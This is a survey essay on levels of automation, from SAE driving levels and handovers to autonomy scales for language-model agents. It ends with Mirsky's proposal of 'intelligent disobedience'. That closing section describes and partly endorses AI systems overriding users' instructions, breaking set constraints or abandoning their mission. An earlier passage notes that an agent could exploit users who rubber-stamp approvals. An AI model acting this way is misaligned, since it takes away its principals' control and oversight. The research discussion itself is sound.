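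Both problems are linked to the car's request for the driver to take over. A car that makes this request must keep driving until she responds, even if part of it has just failed. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz's newest supervised system already has the sensors and computer for SAE Level 3, but mainly lacks duplicate systems for steering, braking and power. An SAE Level 2 car can do without them because its driver is already supposed to be watching. The domain is narrow for a similar reason. A manufacturer that must guarantee a warning before every limit has good reason to exclude rain, roadworks and high speeds, where limits are harder to foresee.

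Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it was still working on an SAE Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has since described a plan to skip SAE Level 3 and offer SAE Level 4 some time after 2030, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*. Other manufacturers are moving towards SAE Level 3. Lambert (2026) reported on 26 October, in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, that Volkswagen has a permit to test an SAE Level 3 car in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver such cars in 2027. GM's car for 2028 would also let the driver look at her phone at motorway speeds.

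### Cars with a supervisor and cars with a help desk

BMW and Mercedes-Benz replaced their SAE Level 3 systems with Level 2 systems. BMW's motorway assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. In the iX3, it is part of a package that costs 1,450 euros, about a quarter of what BMW charged for Personal Pilot L3. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes-Benz plans to offer American drivers hands-free motorway driving at up to 85 mph from spring 2027. Another Mercedes-Benz system can drive through a city from start to destination while the driver supervises.

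So the car with the lower level number drives faster, on more roads and for less money, because its driver still has to notice when the car can't handle a situation, a job that was very expensive to automate. The driver must do this with no guarantee that the car will ask for help, and possibly after an hour in which nothing went wrong. InsideEVs cites critics who think such systems lull people until they are no longer ready to intervene, which is the problem Bainbridge described in process plants. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, a Tesla that was reportedly in the company's supervised "Full Self-Driving" mode killed a pedestrian on a Californian motorway in October 2026. One crash cannot show how often supervision fails, or even that it failed here, but it does show what is at stake when a driver has to catch the car's mistakes.

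Robotaxis at SAE Level 4 have no driver to ask, so their operators employ remote staff. *Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) describes how Waymo's cars send questions to a person when they meet something unusual, such as a confusing arrangement of traffic cones. The person answers or suggests a path, and the car keeps doing the driving.

This arrangement still depends on someone being free to answer. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated the junctions as four-way stops, but some also sent the staff requests for confirmation. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests came at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion. An operator with enough staff for the average number of requests can still have too few when one event prompts requests from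 the whole fleet.

| | Supervised car, SAE Level 2 | Approved lane keeping system, SAE Level 3 | Robotaxi, SAE Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice the limit | The driver | The car | The car |
| Who can help | The driver, at any moment | The driver, on request | Remote staff, with advice |
| If the helper does not respond | The car may carry on into danger | The car stops, normally after ten seconds or more | The car waits or stops safely by itself |

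Drivers can easily miss the difference between SAE Level 2 and SAE Level 3, because hands-free Level 2 cars feel much like Level 3 cars and nothing visible shows whether the driver may look away. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the SAE levels, cites a survey from before any Level 3 car was on sale in Europe, in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Names may have contributed. Another study it cites found that four out of ten cars had Level 2 functions with "pilot" in their names.

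### Should there be levels at all?

In 2012, long before these cars came out, the Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense to stop using autonomy levels. The board, a committee that advises the department, had reviewed the military's work on levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* and found them of little help to designers. The board thought that a level draws attention to the computer when what matters is how people and computers work together, and that a single level cannot describe a mission in which the division of work between them keeps changing. It wanted designers to state which decisions they were giving to the machine and which to people, for each phase of a mission and each rank of the people involved.

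David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who had run the 1999 experiment on automation failures together, disagreed about levels of automation in 2018. Kaber argued in *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling* that the schemes rest on assumptions researchers have not properly tested, and that they describe systems better than they predict how people will perform with them. Endsley replied in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* that designers have to decide how much to automate, whether or not they call it a level, and that experiments have found this decision affects workload, awareness and recovery from failures.

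The experience with cars supports a modest version of Endsley's view. Whether the driver must watch the road is a decision about the level of automation, and it affects nearly everything else, from duplicate brakes to the price. But the level is a poor guide to how the handover will go. The drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator all had the same kind of automation, yet some took more than ten times as long as others to take back control. The handover also depends on what the driver is doing, how urgent the situation is and how the request reaches the driver, none of which the level specifies.

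Thomas Sheridan, co-designer of the 1978 list, and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticised SAE Level 3 in 2019. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the pair objected that the definition does not deal properly with the driver's actual authority and involvement. They looked to the ten-level tradition for a remedy. That makes sense because the older list distinguishes between a computer that waits for approval and one that goes ahead unless somebody objects, and a handover needs a rule for what happens when the driver does not respond. Regulation 157 supplies one such rule by making the car stop.

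Kim and colleagues also report a 2020 criticism of the whole scale by Jack Stilgoe and Erik Stayton, who argued that J3016 implies a ladder on which automation increases steadily, machines replace people task by task, and more automation is better. The carmakers' recent decisions are a good argument against the ladder. BMW and Mercedes-Benz went from SAE Level 3 back to Level 2 and gave customers a system that is useful on more journeys. If Mercedes-Benz follows Burzer's plan, it will next go to Level 4 without returning to Level 3.

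Kim and colleagues looked for something better. At a 2023 conference, they held a three-hour workshop in which seven experts from universities, public bodies and the car industry worked through how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. They also looked at advertisements, press coverage and owners' manuals. Salespeople and journalists use the levels freely, but the manuals the team examined for SAE Level 2 systems leave them out and describe each function under its brand name. Engineers use levels to agree on the rough goal for a new car, then switch to specific features. Policymakers do much the same when they write detailed rules. The requirements in Regulation 157, for example, concern times, speeds and signals.

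The workshop was small and entirely European, and experts spoke on the drivers' behalf, so it is more useful for collecting objections than for measuring how common any confusion is. Kim and colleagues mainly propose describing what a system can do, and where, separately from what the person must do. For the public, they suggest a few named modes without numbers, such as "assisted driving" and "supervised automation". J3016 already recommends giving the domain along with the level, so adopting the first proposal would mostly mean following the standard's existing advice. The second has precedents, including a three-mode scheme from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing organisation.

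They do not claim to have found a clearly better scheme. Earlier researchers who tested alternative names found no good ones for SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4, and the ten-level list has also caused confusion. The middle levels are hard to name because the person's job there is hard to explain. It is simple to tell people that they are driving or that they are passengers, but under any label it takes longer to explain that they are passengers until the car asks them to drive, and that they then have about ten seconds to do so.

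### What a handover needs

A handover works only if the machine detects its limit in time and a person is ready to act. The rules for cars treat these two conditions very differently. The engineers assumed that people would sometimes fail, so a camera should detect when the driver has fallen asleep, and the car stops if she ignores the request to take over.

There is much less protection when the car fails to recognise that it has reached its limit. It sends no request, so the ten seconds for taking over never begin and nothing triggers a stop. The person in the driver's seat might feel a burst tyre, but while reading email she probably won't notice that the car has mistaken a closed lane for an open one. Manufacturers dealt with this mainly by keeping the car out of difficult conditions, which made detection manageable but left customers with a system for traffic jams in dry weather.

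Unlike the car, an email assistant can usually stop without danger. If it leaves the lawyer's letter unanswered overnight, the keeper can deal with it in the morning, so the assistant does not need a camera to check that she is awake. But being able to stop safely helps only if the assistant recognises that it should not answer the letter.

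## Scales for robots and language-model agents (2014 to 2026)

SAE International could define precise levels because driving is a single job with an agreed list of parts, such as steering, watching the road and dealing with a failure. Robots and email assistants do many different jobs, most of which have no such list. Researchers who wanted levels for these systems had to base them on something else, and they did not all choose the same thing.

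### Robots and "Levels of AGI"

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) proposed ten levels for robots in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*. The levels are based on how much a person takes part in operating the robot, and range from teleoperation, where a person steers it from a distance, to full autonomy. The later *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* objects that a single scale like this is too narrow and that researchers mean different things by autonomy. Suppose an experiment finds that people hesitate to deal with an autonomous robot. They may dislike losing control, if autonomy means that users have less of it, or they may find the robot's intelligence threatening, if autonomy means a sophisticated mental faculty.

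In 2023, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* rates a system on how well it performs, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how autonomous it is. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the autonomy scale starts at Level 0, which has no AI. At the higher levels, the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks (1), a consultant that does substantial work when asked (2), an equal collaborator (3), an expert that leads while the person gives guidance (4), and a fully autonomous "agent" (5).

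So the AI's role varies, and its skill is a separate matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, confirms that autonomy is not required to reach a given level of performance or generality on this scale. Morris and colleagues do connect the two, in that more capable AI makes more autonomous roles possible, but people still have to choose a role that is safe and suits the context. The guesthouse keeper could use an assistant that writes excellent letters as an "expert" or keep it as a tool, but one that writes poor letters would make a bad expert.

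Each role also has its own typical risks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a review of this and other scales. People may forget how to write when AI is a tool, grow attached to it when it is a collaborator, and lose their jobs in large numbers when it is an expert.

### The share of tasks done alone

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the SAE levels to AI agents in general. They call the person or group directing an agent its principal. At A.0, the agent acts only as the principal dictates. At A.1, it can do one task automatically. At A.2, it can do a range of tasks automatically, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it does all tasks, but only in certain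 circumstances. At A.5, it does everything without oversight.

The levels differ mainly in the share of tasks that the system does without its principal. That share depends on what counts as one task. If each email is a task, and the assistant answers 59 of the keeper's 60 emails and leaves her the lawyer's letter, it has done nearly all of them. But if she counts correspondence, bookkeeping and complaints as one task each, and the assistant does only correspondence, it has done one in three. The reference to critical decisions at A.3 helps because it takes account of importance as well as number, but it leaves unclear whether the assistant or the keeper must recognise that a decision is critical.

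The adaptation also changes the fallback. An SAE Level 4 car brings itself to a safe stop when it leaves its domain, so a passenger can safely sleep. At A.4, which also has "high" in its name, the principal keeps oversight for cases where the right circumstances do not hold. This makes a person the fallback again, so it could be a problem if the principal is asleep.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on three dimensions besides autonomy: generality, goal complexity and efficacy, which is an agent's power to change its surroundings. An AI adviser that recommends trades has much less efficacy than one that can carry out trades worth millions. The efficacy grade depends on how large the agent's impact is (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) and on where it acts: in a simulation, on the world through human intermediaries, or directly on physical objects. A constrained agent in a simulation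 gets E.1, and each step up in impact or environment adds one, so an agent with comprehensive control of a physical environment gets E.5. An agent that can only observe gets E.0 in any environment.

Adding the steps treats them as equal, as averaging the risk scores did in the TrustX framework. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the grades are rough guides and the weights may need adjusting. Placing the keeper's invoice assistant is a harder problem. It moves real money without a human intermediary, so it fits neither the simulation category nor the middle one, but it doesn't touch physical objects either. Much of what language-model agents do is hard to place for the same reasons.

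They think A.5 is not a desirable goal, because the principal loses control. They allow an exception for a system whose efficacy is wholly contained, whose capabilities are significantly limited, and which reliably does what people intend.

### Who controls the program

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, classify agents by how much the language model controls what a program does. They want developers to stop short of the top level.

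In a "simple processor", the model has no influence on what the program does next. It might summarise an email for the program to display. A "router" chooses between paths that the developers wrote, such as filing a message under bookings or complaints. With a "tool call", the model chooses a function and its inputs, such as a calendar search for 12 August. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue, so it might check the calendar, write to the guest, update the booking and stop. A "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

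Mitchell and colleagues associate higher levels with both less code from developers and less input from users, but the two don't always go together. A router that sorts messages without anyone checking is near the bottom of the scale, yet it involves its user less than an agent at the top that writes code but shows the user every line before running it. Their definition of full autonomy is also somewhat narrower than the table's description, since it requires code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes and runs code inside a test environment it can't escape therefore fits the description but not the definition.

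"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" draws on statements about agents from research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. It identifies 14 values in these statements, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considers how the benefits and risks for each change as the level of autonomy rises. For some values, including efficiency and assistiveness, both the benefits and the risks increase. For privacy, safety and security, the paper concludes that greater autonomy mainly increases the risk. Steps that are harmless separately can combine into something harmful, and an agent that operates a computer as a person would can delete files or spend money without setting off a warning.

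Most of these arguments apply to every step up the scale, but the one about security applies specifically to the last. At the four lower levels, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may open a security breach that they did not foresee. This is a good reason to treat code-writing agents differently, but it supports confining them at least as much as never building them.

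Mitchell and colleagues also cite a case from 1980, when American computer systems wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. A keeper who sees only her assistant's summary of a letter would be in a weaker position, because she has no independent information to check.

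Mitchell and colleagues reply to supporters of full autonomy that humans should keep some control even over AGI. Some of these supporters hope that fully autonomous systems would teach us about human intelligence or make up for human error, and others expect AGI to help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy, but they also think that assistiveness increases at every level, so this conclusion is stronger than their analysis supports. They did not compare rates of harm between levels, so their conclusion that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned judgement.

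### One agent, five roles for its user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), of the University of Washington, distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the original request, and may be another agent. For example, a chatbot that passes a patient's question to a medical agent is the medical agent's user.

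They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that works through sums all day unsupervised, with only a calculator, has more autonomy but less agency than one that has many tools and often stops to ask for feedback.

The paper uses the same imaginary agent, user and task at every level to show what changes between them. The agent's model can operate a computer through its screen, and the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. It shares the computer with its user, who wants help finding out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

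At Feng L1, she is the **operator**. She plans the research and does most of it, while the agent offers help in whatever program she is using. It suggests queries in a search engine, summarises a report when she clicks a button, and suggests code completions when she analyses data in a code editor. It may be able to plan the whole project, but it leaves that to her, and it carries out its own suggestions only if she approves them. Feng and colleagues recommend this arrangement for high-stakes expert work and for people who want to learn a skill.

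At Feng L2, she is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, and she edits it directly. She has the agent read the reports while she works on the hypotheses and the data analysis. When it reaches an article behind a paywall, it tells her, and she lets it skip the article. She sees everything it does and can take over its work at any moment, for example if it keeps repeating the same search or cites papers that do not exist. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* puts Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, at this level. Its examples describe products as they were in June 2025.

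At Feng L3, the agent takes the lead and the user becomes a **consultant**. She can no longer edit the plan herself. If she asks to review the research questions before any data analysis begins, the agent removes the analysis step from the plan. As it works, the agent asks her which areas to explore further and whether its references are reliable. She can comment, pause the agent and request changes to earlier work, but she may have no way to take control.

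At Feng L4, the user is an **approver**, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs consent. Before the agent starts, she can list the actions that require her approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows her its plan without asking for feedback. It collects its sources, asks for the passwords it needs and skips the articles it still cannot open. It picks the datasets itself, and if an analysis tool requires an access key that she does not supply, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Before it writes the report, it asks her to confirm a casual format with bullet points, whereas the L3 agent would have asked what she wanted from the report.

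At Feng L5, she is an **observer**. The agent finds the literature, chooses its own questions, downloads data, writes the code, draws the charts and polishes the report. When something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds a way around. She can read its activity log, but her only way to influence it is an emergency switch that shuts it down.

Even the highest level, L5, leaves the user a form of control, unlike level 10 of the 1978 list. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps. They make exceptions for sealed environments and for information so complex that a person's corrections would make the result worse. Their position is close to that of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and not very far from that of Mitchell and colleagues.

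The levels are ordered more clearly for some kinds of control than for others. The user may lose the ability to take over at L3, her say over the plan at L4, and all control except the off switch at L5. But approval appears at both L1, where the agent needs it for each action it suggests, and L4, where it needs it only for certain actions. An assistant that plans all its own work but asks before every action would have the planning of L4 and the approvals of L1. The five roles combine who plans with who approves, but developers can set these separately.

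The level numbers also do not match those for cars. A driver at SAE Level 3 has to take the wheel when the car signals, but the user of a Feng L3 agent may be unable to take over and can only advise it. The role names can also mislead, because "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of "Levels of AGI" but to the user at Feng L3.

### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability, so a better model does not have to work with less supervision. They also argue that capable agents are useful at all five levels. They illustrate this with sketches of an example agent, but they did not build five versions of it and compare the results.

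The thesis is easiest to defend when a developer wants less autonomy, because the AutoGen setting that makes an agent wait for a person after every step works with any model. People can also give a weak system a lot of autonomy, as the keeper does with her out-of-office message. If she let a weak assistant answer lawyers without supervision, it would be a bad assistant but still at L5, because Feng and colleagues define the level by how developers designed the agent to operate. J3016 likewise leaves a car's feature at SAE Level 5 after it meets a road it cannot handle.

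Difficulties begin when an agent has to decide for itself when to ask the user. A scaffold can enforce "Ask me before you send anything" by holding back every message, but "Ask me if a letter could have legal consequences" only works if the agent can recognise such letters. Feng and colleagues list this kind of recognition among their open questions at three levels. An L1 agent has to detect when a decision depends on the user's preferences, an L3 agent has to know when to consult the user, and an L4 agent has to identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. An L5 agent never asks, so it alone can do without this ability, although it might benefit from it most.

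J3016 defines SAE Level 3 partly by the system's ability to recognise a limit. On this agent scale, a developer can call an agent L3 because it is designed to consult its user, without establishing whether it will do so at the right time.

The same difficulty affects the test that Feng and colleagues propose for finding an agent's level. Reading an agent's code, as Cihon and colleagues did, does not reveal how it interacts with its user, so they suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a threshold, it is at L5. If not, it tries again with a user who provides the kind of help typical of L4, then L3, and so on, until it passes. If $s_k$ is its success rate with the help typical of level $k$, and $T$ is the threshold, its level is

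$$L = \max\{k : s_k \ge T\}$$

An agent would be at L3 if, for example, the threshold were 80 per cent and it succeeded at 60 per cent of the tasks alone, 70 per cent with approvals and 85 per cent when it could consult the user. If the developer then installed a model that succeeded at 82 per cent alone, the agent would move to L5, although nobody had changed its permissions or how it interacts with people. With the old model and a threshold of 70 per cent, it would be at L4. The level is therefore largely a measure of capability, which the thesis was supposed to separate from autonomy.

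Design still has some effect on the result. An agent that must wait for approval will fail the first round, however capable it is. A weak agent that has no way to receive help will fail every round and get no level, even though its developers designed it for L5. So the test measures the least help an agent can manage with, given its abilities and restrictions, which is useful to know but isn't the property that Feng and colleagues defined.

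They also describe what the test should measure both as the involvement an agent requests and as the minimum it needs. These are the same only if the agent asks for help exactly when it needs it. An assistant that confidently replies to the lawyer has requested no involvement, even though it needed a good deal. Two agents might each fail 40 per cent of their tasks when working alone, but one asks for help with most of the tasks it would fail and the other never asks. If the user helps only on request, the agent that asks may pass at L4, while the other will not pass at any level. They differ in their self-models, which are part of their capability.

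Developers can therefore decide who may approve or stop an action, whatever the model can do, but they can't decide in the same way how well the agent will judge when to involve someone. The thesis holds for rules that software can enforce, but it is incomplete for levels that depend on the agent's judgement, including most of Feng L3 and part of L4.

A user can also weaken the developer's choice of level. If she approves every request, her L4 agent does much the same as an L5 agent. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent such rubber-stamping, and they warn that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit it. They add that an L4 agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval is hardly safer than an L5 agent that needs none. They nevertheless want outside bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate.

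Developers may find it hard to choose low autonomy, regardless of what is technically possible. Feng and colleagues suspect that the focus on automation comes partly from benchmarks, which reward agents for completing tasks accurately without help. Such benchmarks give an agent no credit for asking a sensible question.

### Six levels for data work

A scale for one occupation can at least list the tasks involved. In *Data Agents*, a tutorial for a database conference, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) present a scale modelled on J3016 for language-model agents that manage, prepare and analyse data. They complain that the term "data agent" covers everything from simple chatbots that write database queries to products marketed as autonomous data scientists. Mistakes are a particular concern in this field because an error in an early step can spread unnoticed into every later result.

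At data-agent L0, people do all the work. An L1 agent only answers questions. It might suggest better settings for a slow database, which a person then checks and enters. An L2 agent can access the database, so it can try settings, observe the effect and adjust them, but only within a procedure that people designed. At L3, the agent designs the procedure. Given a general aim, it decides which data to collect, how to clean them and what analysis to run, and people review its plans and results. An L4 agent would need no supervision or instructions. It would monitor the data continuously, notice when something became slow or unreliable, and fix it. An L5 agent would invent new methods when the existing ones were not good enough.

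Luo and colleagues consider the step from L2 to L3 crucial and call the systems now attempting it "Proto-L3". They compare 13 of these, including commercial products from Google and Snowflake. Such systems often rely on operations that people defined in advance. They also adapt poorly when data or workloads change, and they don't reason about their own work well enough to diagnose errors before they spread. Luo and colleagues regard fully developed L4 and L5 agents as still speculative.

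This scale uses different criteria at different levels. L0 to L2 differ mostly in who carries out the work, L3 depends on who designs it, and L4 on who decides that it needs doing. L5 depends on how original the agent is, which is a matter of capability. An agent that invented a new algorithm but needed permission to use it would therefore be hard to place.

The data-agent scale takes its six numbers and several of its names from J3016, but its levels require different things. Both scales call level 3 "conditional", but a data agent at L3 still has human supervisors, and Luo and colleagues' definition does not require it to ask them for help, so in that respect it is closer to SAE Level 2. The data-agent scale also goes further than the one for cars, because a data agent at L4 would choose its own goals, while even at SAE Level 5 the passenger chooses the destination.

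### One assistant on several scales

Lassiter and Bent compare several of these scales in their compendium. They observe that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the agent's task performance, Morris and colleagues the agent's role, and Feng and colleagues the user's role. They also include a four-level scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At the first level the system only makes recommendations, at the second it acts if a person approves, at the third it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth it acts with no human involvement. These levels resemble some of those in the 1978 list and, like them, are easier to apply to a single action than to a whole job.

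| Scale | Levels | What varies | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer and colleagues | 10 | How much a person takes part in operating the robot | Fully autonomous robot |
| Morris and colleagues | 6 | The AI's role | Fully autonomous AI |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 6 | The share of tasks done without the principal | All tasks, without oversight |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 5 | How much of the program's course the model decides | The model writes and runs new code |
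| Feng and colleagues | 5 | The user's role | The user can watch or switch the agent off |
| Luo and colleagues | 6 | Who does, designs and initiates the data work | The agent invents new methods |
| OECD | 4 | A person's say over an action | The system acts without a person |

Suppose the keeper's assistant works through her inbox by itself and writes small programs to look up figures in the booking records, but sends nothing until she clicks "yes". It matches the highest level in Mitchell and colleagues' table because it writes and runs code. Its emails put it at the second-lowest level on the OECD scale because she must approve each one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 would probably fit, if sending a message counts as a critical decision. The scales measure different things, so these results are consistent, but someone told only that the assistant was "at the top level" or "at level 2" would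 badly misunderstand it.

Lassiter and Bent state that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if full autonomy means doing every task without oversight. It is false under Mitchell and colleagues' table, which requires only that the model create and execute code. Companies that build agents also disagree on what an agent is. OpenAI describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, which is close to what Feng and colleagues measure. Anthropic describes them as language models that direct their own processes and use of tools, which is closer to Mitchell and colleagues' table.

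Users are often unsure too. In a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues that the compendium cites, some people were wrong about when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they did not know how much it would do in response.

The compendium also collects ways of measuring agents. One is the human intervention rate, which is how often a supervisor steps in. A low rate is hard to interpret on its own, since it can mean that the agent rarely made mistakes or that the supervisor rarely looked. Other measures compare an agent's stated confidence with its actual success, and test whether it is more confident about the tasks it gets right. These would help show whether an agent can tell when to ask for help. Lassiter and Bent list them under learning and adaptation, not autonomy, and none of the scales in the table uses them to assign a level.

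## Mirsky's six levels and the idea of intelligent disobedience (2025)

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) worries that AI systems that work with people are too obedient. An assistant that carries out every instruction also carries out the bad ones, and Mirsky thinks this limits what it can contribute to a team. Many other people who wrote scales for agents worried instead that agents would act with too little supervision.

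Mirsky wants assistants to be capable of what Mirsky calls intelligent disobedience, which means overriding an instruction to serve the person's goal or safety. Suppose the guesthouse keeper is tired of a travel agency's advertisements and tells her email assistant to delete everything the agency has sent, but one of the messages is a booking for forty people. An obedient assistant would delete the booking too. Mirsky wants the assistant to keep it, because the keeper only meant to get rid of advertisements and would not want to lose customers.

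Disobedience of this kind requires a purpose that lasts beyond a single instruction. Mirsky assumes a "persistent mission", which in the keeper's case might be to run the guesthouse well. She also assumes that the AI and its human teammates fully share their objectives. These are large assumptions, and she makes them because weighing one party's aims against the shared ones would add much complexity. Researchers could drop these assumptions later, but she wants them to start with fully cooperative machines, such as guide robots, before they try anything like law enforcement.

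Mirsky published the paper in *AI Magazine* on 1 June 2025. In the abstract, she calls for AI teammates with more agency and mentions disobedience only after introducing the scale of levels. In an extended version dated 27 June, she makes disobedience the main proposal and adds that following instructions can be "counterproductive or unsafe". She revised the extended version on 4 November 2026 but kept its abstract.

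### From a factory arm to a farm

Mirsky gives one example agent for each of her six levels.

| Mirsky level | Example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, No Autonomy | A factory arm that repeats fixed movements without sensing or deciding anything | Program the whole sequence |
| L1, Support | A grammar checker that suggests corrections | Approve every change |
| L2, Occasional Autonomy | A robot vacuum that maps a room and cleans it | Help it avoid new obstacles and resume after a pause |
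| L3, Limited Autonomy | A surgical robot that stitches a wound | Handle complex decisions, unexpected bleeding and any departure from the standard procedure |
| L4, Full Autonomy under Constraints | A warehouse robot that manages stock inside a fenced site | Override or redirect it if necessary |
| L5, Full Autonomy | A "digital agronomist" that decides when to plant, water, fertilise, treat pests and harvest | Nothing, as far as these decisions go |

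The top two levels resemble those for cars because an L4 agent works within limits and an L5 agent does not. But a car's limits are the conditions of its operational design domain, while a warehouse robot's limits can also include rules about what it is authorised to do, such as staying out of a zone that it is able to cross.

Mirsky puts the factory arm at L0 because it makes no decisions, even though it may work all night with nobody in the building. The keeper's out-of-office message would probably be at L0 as well, although it goes to dozens of people without supervision. Working without a supervisor is therefore not enough for a high level on this scale. The agent also has to sense something and make a choice, so the levels measure some capability along with autonomy. Mirsky uses "agency" and "autonomy" for much the same thing, whereas Feng and colleagues separate the two.

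### The dog that stays on the kerb

The model for intelligent disobedience is a guide dog. In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) describe a blind handler who wants to cross a road and does not know that a car is approaching. The dog stalls. The handler says "hop up", the usual command for a guide dog to move on. Trainers teach guide dogs to ignore this command when obeying would be dangerous, so the dog stays where it is.

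Mirsky and Stone wanted engineers to build a robot that could do a guide dog's work. They wrote that only about 2 per cent of blind people work with guide dogs. A dog costs more than $50,000 to breed, raise, train and place, and it retires after less than ten years. Inventors had already produced canes, walkers and phone apps that warn of obstacles, but these warnings do not physically stop the user. Mirsky and Stone proposed a robot that would make the final decision in specific, dangerous situations.

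Intelligent disobedience requires reasoning about the person's goal, so Mirsky and Stone did not count every safety device as disobedient. A smart wheelchair that refuses to drive into a wall restricts its user, but it does not reason about where the user is going. Mirsky and Stone divided the reasoning required for intelligent disobedience into five steps, which Mirsky reused in 2025.

Suppose a blind man is walking with a robot guide to a pharmacy across a busy road. There are two crossings nearby. At the nearer one, he says "hop up" while a car is coming.

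1. **Global objectives.** The robot has standing aims that apply on every walk, above all to keep the man safe. To apply them here, it has to understand the road and also know what it can do itself, for example how quickly it can stop.
2. **Local objectives.** It works out what he wants at the moment, which is to reach the pharmacy. If it isn't sure, it can ask him, an advantage over a dog, though it also has to judge when a question would only be an interruption.
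3. **Plan recognition.** It works out how he intends to get there. Both crossings lead to the pharmacy, and his position and his command suggest that he has chosen the nearer one.
4. **Consistency check.** It compares his instruction with the standing aims and finds a conflict, since stepping forward now would put him in front of the car.
5. **Mediation.** It decides what to do about the conflict. It can stand still until the car has passed, or lead him to the other crossing. It also has to choose how firmly to hold him back, because a sudden stop could make him fall. If he were merely drifting towards the edge of the pavement, a gentle correction would do.

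A robot could detect the car and stop without the second and third steps, as the wheelchair does at the wall, but it needs them to find an alternative that the man would accept. Mistakes in these steps can also do the most harm. If the robot wrongly thinks he is going to the bus stop, it might lead him away from the pharmacy while trying to help him.

Mirsky and Stone think the robot should avoid disobeying when talking is enough. If an instruction merely fits badly with the man's own goal, the robot can explain the problem or ask what he meant. They would judge the consistency check by how promptly the robot notices conflicts and by the percentage it resolves without disobeying. They also want the robot to be "certain enough" of its understanding before it overrides a command, but they don't give a threshold.

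They acknowledge that their proposal raises an ethical problem. A care system should respect the autonomy of the person it helps, but a robot that makes the final decision will sometimes fail to do so. They add that the robot's designers become accountable for the decisions it overrides.

### Disobedience from L0 to L5

Mirsky describes what an override might look like at each level. An L0 factory arm that stops because of a faulty motor only appears to override its instructions. An L1 grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document even though the user has dismissed the suggestion. An L2 vacuum refuses an order to continue cleaning when a small animal is in its path. An L3 surgical robot pauses a human operator's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding.

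An agent can briefly exceed its level by disobeying. The grammar checker is at L1 because it normally changes nothing without approval, but in the example it changes the document against the user's decision. A level on this scale therefore describes how an agent usually works.

A sensor and a fixed rule would be enough to keep the vacuum from running over an animal, even if it had no model of what its owner wants. By the criterion that Mirsky and Stone applied to the wheelchair, this would be an ordinary safety restriction. Either the idea of intelligent disobedience became broader between 2021 and 2025, or some of the examples in the later paper do not quite fit it.

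Mirsky expects high-level disobedience to be riskier in surgery, education and mental health than in navigation. Navigation has a clear goal of getting somewhere safely and well-defined traffic laws, and a robot guide's sensors show within seconds whether the road was safe. The other fields involve goals within goals, few clear rules, and results that may take months to appear. If a tutoring program overrides a teacher's instruction, for example, there may never be clear feedback on whether that was right.

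At L4, disobedience means breaking the constraints. The warehouse robot normally stays out of a restricted safety zone, but in an emergency it drives through. The L5 agronomist goes further and switches the farm to a completely different type of plant, which its original mission description does not cover. It is hard to see how the mission is still persistent. If the farmer wanted wheat and the agronomist plants lavender, it has abandoned the mission that was supposed to justify its disobedience.

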